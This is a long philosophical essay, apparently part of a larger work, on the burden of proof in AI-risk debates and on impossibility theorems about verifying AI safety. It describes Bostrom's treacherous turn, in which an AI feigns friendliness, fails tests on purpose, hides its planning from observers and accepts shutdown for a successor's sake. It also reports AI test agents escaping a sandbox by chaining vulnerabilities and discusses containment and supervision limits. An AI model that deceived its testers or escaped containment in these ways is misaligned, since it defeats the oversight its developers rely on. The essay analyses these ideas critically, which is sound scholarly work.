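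In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more interested in where the probabilities come from than in whether the scenarios are silly. They ask what you would do if they told you there was an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, and answer, "You would ask to see our evidence." They also make a political argument that a government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast must be able to justify the forecast to those people, for example to companies that want to release their models openly. They don't object to academics making such forecasts.

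The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes furthest, in a video that *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) transcribes. She says that because nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than us, nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build one. She concludes that the idea is purely speculative and says, "There's no rational basis for concern".

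None of these writers sets out the argument formally, and they would not all accept every step, but something like the following lies behind much of what they say:

1. "AI is dangerous" is an existential claim. It says that some AI system, in some situation, leads to harm.
2. A single witness would settle it.
3. Nobody has produced one.
4. Whoever makes an existential claim has to support it or lose the point.
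5. So until somebody produces a witness, everyone else may set the claim aside.

Step 4 is the principle about positive claims, and it has the weaknesses shown by the example of the rats in the cellar. Step 5 can only mean declining to act on the claim, since a lack of evidence for it doesn't make it false. Step 3 matters most, but how much depends on how likely people were to find a witness if there was one. The legal scholar John Danaher has examined a case in which they might have no chance of finding one.

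### An AI that behaves well until it is strong

Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, starts from Nick Bostrom's argument for doom in the book *Superintelligence*. The argument has three premises. The first AI that is far better than people at achieving its goals could gain enough of a lead to shape the future as it liked. Its goals could be almost anything, because intelligence doesn't make an AI benevolent. And whatever its goals were, it would probably seek resources, including the ones people need to live. Bostrom concludes that humanity could easily go extinct.

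Critics propose testing an AI repeatedly in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom replies that the AI could make what he calls a "treacherous turn". A hostile AI that was clever enough would realise that testers release only friendly ones, so it would act friendly and show its real aims only once it was too strong to stop. It might also hide its abilities by failing hard tests on purpose. If its programmers watched its internal workings, it could anticipate this and disguise its planning as something innocuous. It might even let them destroy it if it had worked out that they would build a successor with similar goals.

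Danaher doubts that any amount of good behaviour by an AI would satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn against several safety proposals and warns readers not to interpret it too narrowly. He also thinks that a risk to all of humanity deserves attention even when it is fairly unlikely.

Danaher compares this with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some suffering seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer that burns in a forest fire with nobody around to see it. Many atheists infer that it probably has none, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reject that inference because human minds are limited and God may have reasons we can't grasp. Bostrom also appeals to a mind far beyond ours, but he does so to deny that an AI's apparent goodness is evidence that it is good.

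Sceptical theists hold that any suffering might, for all we know, be necessary for some greater good. Their critics say this implies that if we found a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death, we should be paralysed, because helping might prevent that good. Since we obviously should help, the critics conclude that sceptical theism must be wrong. Danaher takes no side on whether they are right, but he finds a similar problem for Bostrom. If an AI could hide how intelligent it is, then one might be doing so already. Writing in 2015, Danaher suggested Google's self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, which might be waiting for us to let them onto the roads and into the hospitals.

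He thinks this consequence supports two opposing arguments. One is a *reductio*, an argument that rejects an idea because it leads to absurdity. It is absurd to suspect Watson, so we should give up or revise the idea that makes us suspect it. Engineers constantly and successfully infer how their systems will behave from how they have behaved. Refusing to let them do so for AI looks like applying David Hume's doubt about whether the sun will rise tomorrow to one kind of machine. Nobody can refute that doubt, but everyone still expects the sunrise. If this argument works, AI may still be risky, but testers can again learn something from good behaviour, and those who worry about AI need more than a story about what is possible.

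The other argument is *a fortiori*: the case for worry is even stronger than Bostrom thinks. His scenarios seem outlandish, but we know very little about what a superintelligence could do. If he is right to take them seriously, he should be far more worried than he is, and we should shut down all AI research and hope that no existing system has already made the turn. Danaher adds that in one respect the case for suspicion is stronger for an AI than for God. If God made everything, then everything we see is evidence of his intentions, but we would see the AI only in a contrived environment. We can't rely on the benefits of AI either, since we couldn't tell whether apparent benefits now would prove beneficial in the long run.

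Danaher doesn't choose between the two. He says people in this debate first need to settle how plausible a scenario has to be to count at all.

He never mentions Russell's teapot, but the formula for empty searches applies here, with p as the probability that an AI is deceiving its testers and d as the probability that the tests would reveal it. If a deceiver would pass every test that an honest system passes, then d is zero and the tests leave p unchanged, so passing them is no reason for reassurance or alarm. For Watson, p was tiny before testing because its builders knew roughly what kind of program it was, so it is still tiny and nobody needs to suspect Watson. For a future system much more capable than its builders, people disagree about p and will go on disagreeing. The treacherous turn by itself therefore justifies neither suspicion of Watson nor a shutdown of all research. It only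 makes the conclusion depend on the starting probability, as Russell did by making his teapot too small to see. People agree that the teapot is very unlikely to exist, but they have no such agreement about deception by future AI.

I think the comparison with Hume is unfair to Bostrom, though. The sun has no stake in what astronomers conclude about it, while an employee who knows that the auditors come in March has a reason to keep the books straight that month. Wondering what he does in April is an ordinary worry about a biased sample, not scepticism about induction, and companies deal with it by sending auditors unannounced. Unannounced audits also show the limits of Bostrom's idea, because to keep d at zero, an AI would have to tell tests from real situations every time and never slip. A clumsier deceiver would sometimes get caught, and clumsy deceivers would probably come before perfect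 ones. Bostrom allows that there may be a brief moment when an AI first thinks of deception and hasn't yet hidden it, but he thinks it could quickly hide the evidence. Anyone who believes that the first serious deceiver will also be flawless should explain why.

### Asking how humanity will survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne try to turn the sceptics' challenge around. They complain that the natural response to stories of destruction is to call them speculative. So they ask for stories of survival instead, and say that doing so "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics to explain how humanity will survive".

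The argument for destruction in their paper has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, and they find four main ways this could happen. Each has its own difficulty:

| Survival story | Why humanity survives | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes powerful enough | Progress has been fast, and talent and money are pouring in |
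| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Every country and company gains by carrying on, and the ban would have to last for thousands of years |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems keep them from destroying us | Resources are scarce, and people plan to control AI, so their goals will probably conflict with ours |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable the dangerous systems | More powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and reliability has limits |

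This list is useful, but it doesn't shift the burden in the way Cappelen and colleagues suggest. A sceptic can be confident that one of the stories will come true without knowing which. The chance of destruction is the chance that all four fail, and Cappelen and colleagues estimate it by supposing at each stage that the earlier stories have failed. If each story then has an even chance of saving us, for example, the chance of destruction is (1/2)⁴, or a little over 6%. To get below 1%, a sceptic would need about a 68% chance of success at each stage. Cappelen and colleagues say that anyone who wants to rule out a significant risk has to be unreasonably confident. Being 68% sure of something is not unreasonable in itself, but it may be hard to justify for the later stories, which have to work against systems that nobody has managed to prevent.

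The list also deals with Marcus's question rather quickly. The paper doesn't consider exactly how AI would destroy humanity, and it defines an "extremely powerful" system as one with the abilities needed to threaten our survival. So a sceptic who thinks AI will get much smarter than people but never be able to kill all of them has to classify his view as a technical plateau, even though he expects no plateau in intelligence. Evidence that AI keeps improving counts much less against him than against someone who thinks progress will stop. But the paper also counts people losing the ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive, and an AI wouldn't need to hunt down the crews of submarines to bring that about.

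The survival stories do show that the sceptic has commitments too, as Garvey argued the atheist does. Someone who merely declines to believe in AI doom needs no survival story, but someone who calls it preposterous is claiming that at least one of the four stories is almost certain to be true, and it's fair to ask why.

### Whether the danger claim is extraordinary

Sceptics often argue that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. An "extraordinary" claim can be understood as one with a low starting probability, so it takes strong evidence to make it likely. Some people who worry about AI accept the rule but deny that it applies to their claims.

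The LessWrong forum post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* derives AI ruin from five assumptions: AI keeps getting better, intelligence always helps, nobody knows how to align AI with human values, resources are finite, and nobody could stop an AI that was smarter than people. It concludes that if all five are true, "AI risk is the ordinary claim" and the claim that AI is safe is the extreme one. A reader replied that every rational person thinks their conclusions follow naturally from the evidence, so by this test no claim would ever look extraordinary to the person making it. This seems right. The argument also depends heavily on its assumptions, especially the last, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The same reader thought a better argument was that most people already believe AI is risky, which makes the optimist's claim the unusual one. But that only shows that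 the belief is common, and Russell's remarks about ancient books and Sunday teaching apply to common beliefs about AI as well.

Pinker had argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to superintelligence, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a compelling argument for placing the limit at any particular point, such as just below human level. He also mentions a 2017 spoof paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. This is a good answer to people who find it extraordinary that AI should overtake us, but it does much less to answer Marcus, who expects that to happen eventually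 and wants to know what comes next.

Häggström's reply to Hattiangadi is the most effective of these, because it shows that her argument would dismiss every future technology. The argument's only premise about AI is that nobody has built the superhuman kind yet. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström says that, by Hattiangadi's reasoning, Rutherford was justified and the 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons had no rational basis. However, Häggström could choose his example knowing how it turned out, and people have also predicted many inventions that never arrived. His reply refutes a rule for ignoring forecasts, but it doesn't make any particular forecast likely.

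Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a commentary that takes the sceptics' side, also draws its example from nuclear physics. In 1942 scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project wondered whether an atomic explosion might set off a nuclear reaction that burned up the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that it couldn't. The commentary rightly presents this as a model of discipline, but it is an odd example to use in arguing that the burden should fall on whoever raises the alarm. Nobody had seen such a reaction or had extraordinary evidence that one would occur, yet the people building the bomb took the bare possibility seriously and ruled it out. They could do so because they had a theory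 that covered the whole atmosphere at once, and nobody has a theory like that for AI.

Without a theory or past cases to count, people can only guess the starting probability, and their guesses differ widely. According to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), nine expert forecasters in 2023 put the probability of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5%, while 89 superforecasters and other experts put AI-caused extinction by the end of this century at 0.38%. Some of that gap comes from asking different questions about different dates. The philosopher Carissa Véliz concludes that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless". But she also thinks the lower figure is probably closer, which is hard to justify if we are clueless. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about aliens has the same difficulty. We laugh at the 80% because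 we already think alien landings very unlikely, and if there are no comparable past cases for AI, we can't be as confident about it.

Some of the alarm about AI also comes from insiders. Marcus quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% and says that his company has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. His warning is some evidence of danger, since he works for an AI company and has seen its work from the inside. Marcus replies that such people have little expertise in how the world works beyond their technical field, which is a fair reason to trust Hubinger more about the missing plan than about the 10%. Andreessen would add that some executives profit from alarm because regulation keeps out competitors. That may be true, but it's no reason to think they are wrong.

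### What would count as a witness

"AI is dangerous" covers several claims, and they differ in what would witness them.

One claim is that AI systems sometimes do harmful things that nobody authorised. Known examples include the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. So step 3 of the sceptics' argument is false for this claim, and the people who made the claim have met their burden of proof. Sceptics can still dispute what the break-in is an example of, as Popper's stubborn defender did with the black bird. A break-in during a test of hacking ability is an example of unauthorised action, but not of a desire to hurt anybody. The teapot comparison still doesn't fit something that has already happened.

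In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet by linking hijacked computers under a single controller. The sceptics' argument fits this claim best, because the claim is specific, an actual takeover would prove it, and none had yet happened. But waiting for a takeover means waiting for the harm. With most technologies that has been tolerable. As Häggström says, when an inventor dies in a crash, others learn from it and improve the design. Partial evidence is also available, since researchers could test whether agents can capture machines on a closed network. Amodei would have to accept some such test, because he said only that a takeover could happen, and if twelve months pass without one, he can still say that it could have.

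The claim that an AI system is deceiving its testers can mean two things. If it means that some systems sometimes deceive, catching one doing so would prove it. If it means that a particular system is deceiving us so well that no test will ever show it, nothing could prove it until it is too late, and the claim is like Russell's teapot. When someone makes this second claim with no reason beyond the possibility, Russell's answer applies: the burden of proof is on the person making the claim, and others don't have to disprove it.

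Nobody can witness human extinction in advance, and nobody would be around to report it afterwards. If people must set aside the claim that AI could cause it until there is a witness, they will always set it aside, whether it is true or false, so their doing so is no evidence either way. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence it may be too late. The teapot comparison fits in this respect, since nobody has seen the thing claimed or ever will.

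The comparison with Russell's teapot fits badly in one respect, because Russell designed the teapot so that no observation could bear on it. The extinction claim is the conclusion of an argument whose steps people can investigate separately, such as whether AI systems will keep improving, whether they pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and whether people can detect and switch off the ones that do. Similarly, nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out humanity, yet Narayanan and Kapoor accept that we can estimate the risk because we can observe other asteroids and understand the physics. They argue that nobody can do the same for AI, but that is a good reason to distrust any exact estimate of the risk, including a very low one.

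Whether the extinction claim is unfalsifiable, like Russell's teapot, depends partly on how its proponent defends it. Andreessen's challenge is fair, and goes unanswered, if the proponent says only that nobody can prove extinction won't happen, or explains away every reassuring result as a cunning AI's deception. He can answer it by saying which steps his argument relies on and what would make him give one up, even though he can't point to an extinction caused by AI. Putting a date on the forecast doesn't help much. If everyone is still alive in 2031, that will refute someone who was certain we would be dead by 2030, but it will be only weak evidence against someone who put the chance at 10%.

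## The view that AI safety can never be established

An example of harm could show that an AI system is dangerous, but some computer scientists argue that no test or other method could establish that a system will never do harm. That view is itself a universal negative. Yudkowsky made this point in a passage that appears in the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that the claim that friendly AI is impossible covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Holders of the view therefore need an argument that covers every case at once, like Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. Most of them look for it in a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936.

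### From testing to the halting problem

In 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing shows the presence of bugs but never their absence, which is Popper's asymmetry between falsifying and verifying universal statements, applied to software.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, a preprint, put the remark in exact terms. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a violation. An example is "the program never leaves its sandbox", a sandbox being a closed environment that should keep a program away from everything outside it. They then define a relation

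Viol(P, x, s),

which holds if program P, running on input x, has produced a violation within s steps. The limit on steps matters. Without it, someone who had watched the program for a week and seen nothing go wrong wouldn't know whether to keep watching. With it, anyone can settle the question for a given P, x and s by running the program for s steps and looking.

A program is unsafe if some input leads to a violation after some number of steps:

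∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s).

It is safe if no input ever does:

∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s).

Logicians call the first kind of statement Σ₁ (sigma-one) and the second Π₁ (pi-one). The 1 means that the statement has one block of quantifiers, either "there is" or "for all", followed by a condition that a computer can check in a finite time. An input that breaks the program is a witness, which proves the Σ₁ statement. Passed tests can't prove the Π₁ statement this way, because each one shows only that ¬Viol holds for one input.

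So far the argument only restates Dijkstra's remark about testing in symbols. Turing's theorem also rules out cleverer methods of sorting safe programs from unsafe ones. The theorem concerns the halting problem, which is the question of whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. It shows that no program answers this question correctly for every program. Suppose a program H did. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

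Kang and Kim show that a perfect safety checker would solve the halting problem. Let Q be a program that violates the specification, say by deleting every file on the computer. For any program e, let Pₑ be the program that runs e and then does what Q does. Pₑ deletes the files if e stops and never reaches the deletion if e runs forever, so it is unsafe exactly when e stops. Anyone who could sort all programs into safe and unsafe could therefore find out whether e stops by checking Pₑ.

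For example, let e be a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, unsettled since 1742, is that there is no such number. Pₑ is only a few lines long and easy to understand, but nobody knows whether it would ever delete the files. A checker that worked on every program would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture and every other open question of the same form.

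The proof assumes that some program can violate the specification, since otherwise every program is trivially safe. It also assumes that running e first neither causes a violation nor prevents Q from causing one afterwards. Both assumptions seem reasonable for a specification about deleting files. Several other proponents of this view rely on Rice's theorem, a related result from 1953 that applies to any property of what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it.

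### Why better testing doesn't help

AI systems are getting good at finding bugs, but Kang and Kim prove that no tester, however clever, can get around Turing's result. They consider a loop in which a "proposer" suggests inputs and a checker runs the program on each one. The loop outputs "unsafe" at the first violation, and "no violation found" if it reaches a preset limit on the number of inputs. An "unsafe" output is always correct, because the loop has found an input that causes a violation. But the loop outputs "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs.

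If there were only finitely many such programs, somebody could put them in a table and make the loop output "unsafe" for each one. The corrected loop would then be right about every program, which is impossible. This argument doesn't depend on how the proposer chooses its inputs, so it applies equally to a proposer that tries them in numerical order and to one trained on every attack ever written.

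Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, just as infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a trillion but people rarely come across one. The result doesn't show how common the mistakes are, or whether any of them involve programs that somebody would write, and Kang and Kim accept that a better proposer finds more violations within the same limit. On their strict definition, people have "assurance" of a statement only when they have a derivation of it, and assurance has no degrees. This is Grayling's strict sense of "prove", and by definition tests can't provide it. Whether a long clean record gives good reason to rely on a system is a separate question.

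Removing the limit helps an attacker more than a defender. A loop that eventually tries every input will find a violation in any unsafe program, but it runs forever on a safe one, and until it finds a violation, nobody watching can tell whether the program is safe. Kang and Kim illustrate this with two events from 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, OpenAI published about 700 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. In both cases an AI model proposed candidates and a program checked them. But mathematicians want the existential claim "there is a proof", and if the search fails, they have lost only time. The people responsible for a sandbox want the universal claim that nothing can get out, and they rely on that claim while the search has yet to find an escape. OpenAI had tested and validated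 its sandbox before July, but the agents combined previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out through the registry that supplied their software packages.

### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had used almost the same construction to reach a more dramatic conclusion. The paper defines a function Harm(R, D) that outputs "true" if running program R on input D would harm humans, and a controller that blocks R if the output is "true" and allows it otherwise. It then describes a program that carries out an arbitrary computation and calls HarmHumans() afterward. This program harms people exactly when the computation stops, so Harm would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The paper concludes that no algorithm can contain a superintelligence, which it assumes could run any program and would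 take the state of the world as its input.

Safety here means that no human comes to harm, which is close to the ordinary meaning. The proof doesn't need a definition of harm, only the assumption that some routine causes it. Containment has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary speech, because the controller has to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Anyone can write a controller that blocks everything. A more useful controller would allow only the runs it could prove harmless, and would block some harmless ones by mistake. Most people would call both controllers safe, but neither meets this definition of containment, and the theorem doesn't rule out either.

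The assumption about superintelligence raises another problem. If the machine can run any program, and one of the instructions available to those programs harms humans, then some input makes it harm humans, so it is not safe on every input. This conclusion does not depend on Turing's work, though no algorithm can work out in general which inputs cause the harm. If the harmful instruction is not available, the ability to run any program makes no difference. A programming language can express every possible computation and still have no instruction for deleting files. Alfonseca and colleagues could reply that an AI might do harm just by talking, and they cite Yudkowsky's experiments on whether an AI that only answers questions could manipulate people into releasing it. That is a serious worry, but it is based on what we know about people rather than on computability theory.

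Alfonseca and colleagues claim only to have proved that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem. They say that in the best case people will have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. They point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people use their phones every day with good reason for confidence. They think it isn't obvious that this "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence, and say computability theory can't settle the matter.

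One of the paper's examples has since become evidence that people can solve individual cases of an undecidable problem. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine with n states that writes as many symbols as any n-state machine can before stopping. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the five-state record holder stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, although nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining machines and confirmed the record. The general problem is still undecidable, and the work of solving particular cases grows without limit as the machines get larger. The six-state machine that held the record in 2021 ran for more than 10^36,534 steps.

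### Who checks the checker

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, gives a different argument for this view. A proof is only as reliable as the person or program that checked it, so each checker must also be checked, without end. He concludes that more checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct but can never guarantee it. He thinks this applies especially to AI, because an AI system learns and acts in new situations, and he suggests that more capable systems are harder to predict and control. He therefore describes AI as "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

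The regress is real, but it affects all knowledge. Somebody has to check Euclid's proof too, and that person might make a mistake, but this is no reason to suspect that there is a largest prime. Yampolskiy seems to accept this, since he says in his acknowledgements that his own argument is not certain to be correct "but probably is". His standard is stricter than Grayling's strict sense of "prove", because it demands certainty that nobody has made a mistake in the deduction, and nothing, including safety, can be proved by that standard. He also says that probabilistic checking should be able to give us "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", which is as much as most people would ask for.

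His claim about capability and control is more specific to AI. He quotes Gerwin Klein, a researcher in formal verification, who says that if you build a system that can behave in truly unexpected ways, then by definition you can't verify that it is safe. This doesn't follow, because a system can be unpredictable in some respects and completely predictable in the one that matters. The programmers of a chess program may be surprised by every move it makes, but they can still verify that it never makes an illegal move, as long as one part of the code lists the legal moves and the rest can only choose from that list.

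### Safety as never being wrong

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, so it answers each question correctly or abstains. A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

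In the simplest version of the proof, system A always produces some response. A program G runs A on the question "Does G always stop?" and loops forever if A answers yes. Otherwise, G stops at once. A yes would be false, so if A is safe, it never answers yes, and G stops. A human who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that G stops, but A can never give that answer.

This definition of safety is closer to truthfulness. Under it, a system that accurately explains how to make nerve gas is safe, and a chatbot that gets a football score wrong is unsafe. Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that people deploying real systems may rely on more practical notions of safety.

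Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem also doesn't support the view that safety can never be established. It assumes a system that is safe and that people trust, perhaps because they have proved it safe, and shows that such a system must leave certain questions about itself unanswered. People have the same limitation. If you have to answer truthfully, you can't say yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", but a friend who sees you stay silent knows that the answer is no. Staying silent doesn't make you unsafe, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

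### Safety as zero harm

The preprint *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) defines perfect safety in a way that is closer to the strongest form of "this system is safe". Yao treats an AI system as a policy, a rule that turns each input into an output, and calls the policy perfectly safe if its output causes zero harm for every input. Like the strongest form, this definition covers every input, but it leaves out the situations in which people use the outputs.

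Yao claims that the safe policies have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of a neural network's possible parameter settings. Similarly, a line takes up no area on a dartboard, so a dart thrown at random has no chance of hitting it exactly. The claim covers policies that stay safe when the input changes by up to some distance ε. The proof defines a safety margin as the distance from the inputs to the boundary where outputs become unsafe, and counts a policy as safe if its margin is at least ε. Yao states that the margin changes continuously with the parameters, then argues that an arbitrarily small change in the parameters can push any safe policy's margin below ε.

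Those two statements conflict. If a policy's margin is exactly ε, a tiny change may push it below ε. But if the margin is 2ε, continuity means that all sufficiently small changes leave it above ε, so the policy is surrounded by a region of safe policies with positive volume.

A very small network provides a counterexample. Let its output for input x be

c + a · max(0, ux + v),

where a, c, u and v are the parameters, and call an output safe if it is positive. Whenever a and c are both positive, the output is at least c for every input, so the network is always safe. That covers a quarter of all possible settings. Yao's plain-language summary ties the result to safety rules that depend on facts about the world missing from the training data, but the proof makes no use of such facts.

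Yao also sampled 50,000 simple policies at random and found that 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below 1%. This is a looser property than zero harm, so the experiment doesn't test the theorem. It does suggest that safe policies are rare among random ones, but random sampling can't show whether training finds safe ones. Working programs are also extremely rare among random strings of characters, and programmers still write them because they don't choose characters at random.

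### From every program to this program

Turing's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't follow that nobody can show a particular program to be safe. Kang and Kim themselves call that inference a misreading.

Suppose e now searches for an odd number whose square is even. Running Pₑ for a century without seeing it delete any files wouldn't prove that it never will. But an odd number times an odd number is always odd, so the search never stops and Pₑ never reaches the deletion. This proof covers every step of an endless run because it uses a fact about all odd numbers.

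Some safe programs have no such proof. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some true Π₁ statements unproved, and the Goldbach program's safety may be one of them. So a program may be unsafe, provably safe, or safe without a proof in the theory people are using. To conclude that AI safety can never be established, one would have to show that no AI system worth building is provably safe, and none of these theorems shows that.

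A defender of the view could reply that the odd-number program was easy to verify because somebody wrote it so that people could understand it. A neural network instead comes from training, which adjusts an enormous number of parameters until the outputs look good, and there is no particular reason to expect the result to have a structure that a proof could use. Nobody has a specification for harm, either. Kang and Kim's relation Viol has to be checkable by running a program for a fixed number of steps. "Left the sandbox" may qualify, but "led to harm" doesn't, since whether bad medical advice harms a patient depends on whether she follows it and what happens afterwards.

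This argument is better than the one from undecidability, and it may be right about the systems companies now build. But it depends on how people train networks and how well they can define harm, both of which can change. If the problem is that nobody can define harm completely, solving the halting problem would not remove it.

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to extend the impossibility result to systems that rewrite their own code. He defines an alignment property as any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, so "always outputs an even number" would qualify. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether such a property will still hold after the program next modifies itself. He concludes that people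 can certify a system's lasting safety only once it has stopped changing what it computes.

The theorem is about an algorithm that must work for every program, so it doesn't show that no particular system can be proved safe. Suppose a thermostat rewrites its own heating schedule every night, but a fixed piece of code that it can't alter turns the heating off at 25 degrees. The thermostat may never settle on a schedule, but its makers can prove that it will never heat the house above 25 degrees, as long as the sensor and switch work.

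Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument against using one AI to supervise another. He says a supervisor good enough to check a general AI would itself be a general AI, so it would need a supervisor too. But checking can be much easier than doing. If the supervised system has to supply a proof that each change it proposes is safe, a simple program can check the proof without being able to find it. Gumbau Mezquita classes such schemes as sacrifices, because the system gives up changes that it can't prove safe. He is right that this is a sacrifice, but nobody knows how much usefulness the system would lose.

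### Finite machines and machines that halt

Turing's theorem is about idealised machines with unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ possible states, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. Kang and Kim concede that, strictly, the theorem doesn't apply to real machines. They reply that a real machine has billions of bits and therefore far too many states for anyone to check, just as a language model has far too many possible inputs.

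This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to check every state, but it weakens the case for the view. If a real machine's safety is hard to establish only because there are too many cases to check, people can establish it whenever they find a way to reason about the cases together. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, far more than anyone could test, but engineers can prove that it is correct from the way each digit carries over to the next.

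Other authors offer versions of the impossibility argument for finite cases. Gumbau Mezquita notes that chess has a finite number of positions, but nobody could examine them all, and he argues that checking even one fixed finite system can be just as hopeless. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any time limit T there is a program that a short argument proves will not stop within T steps, although their safe system can't establish this in much less than T steps. Yao proves that checking whether a policy on m-bit inputs is perfectly safe is "coNP-complete", which means that a fast method for every policy would also give fast methods for many other problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

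Yao's result is correct for zero harm, and it extends to error rates below 1 in 2ᵐ, where m is the input length in bits. It doesn't cover the one-in-a-billion rates that people would demand of powerful AI, although Yao claims it does. When m is 30 or more, 1 in 2ᵐ is less than one in a billion, so the result doesn't apply to that rate. When m is 29 or less, there are at most about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all.

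These finite results concern the policies that are hardest to check, and the developer decides which policy to build. Yao defends the focus on worst cases by saying that a capable AI would seek out its own. That is a fair reason to worry about rare inputs, but the worst cases in these results are policies.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) base their proposal on this choice in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and they recommend not building arbitrary models. Developers would start with a finite set of operations that they have proved aligned, build systems only from those, and ensure that every system halts. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (de Melo, 2024), calls this the "intrinsically hard-aligned" approach.

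Halting helps less than the paper's title suggests. If a program always halts, anyone can find out what it does on one input by running it, but not what it does on every input. Suppose a program takes an input x, runs another program e for x steps, and deletes the files if e has stopped by then. It halts on every input, but it is safe only if e never stops, so deciding which programs of this kind are safe is as hard as the halting problem. Language models already halt, because they do a limited amount of arithmetic for each token and developers limit the number of tokens, and this hasn't made them easy to verify.

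Building a system from operations proven safe is more promising, but the operations must also be safe in combination. Reading a file is harmless and so is sending an email, but a system that can do both can email a user's passwords to a stranger. Gumbau Mezquita objects that even if each finite system is checkable in principle, no algorithm can certify a property across every finite configuration that a self-modifying system might reach. But a developer doesn't need an algorithm that covers every such configuration after proving that one design is safe, including every change it can make to itself.

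### What holders of the view recommend

People who hold this view draw different practical conclusions. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice from 2012 that an AI should never be let out of its box "regardless of circumstances". By 2020 Yampolskiy was saying that the best we can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this isn't good enough where human extinction is possible. Yao sees three options: limit AI to what people can verify, accept risks that nobody can verify, or invent new methods. Yao also compares current practice to criminal negligence in other kinds of engineering.

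Kang and Kim conclude that people should design a system that contains an agent so that they can prove the system safe before deploying it, instead of building it first and looking for a proof later. They add that a proof would move the risk elsewhere, for example to a mismatch between the deployed system and the one in the proof. Their advice is easier to follow if the proof covers the sandbox around the agent, which is ordinary software that people can write with a proof in mind. But a perfect sandbox would still let through a harmful answer to a user's question.

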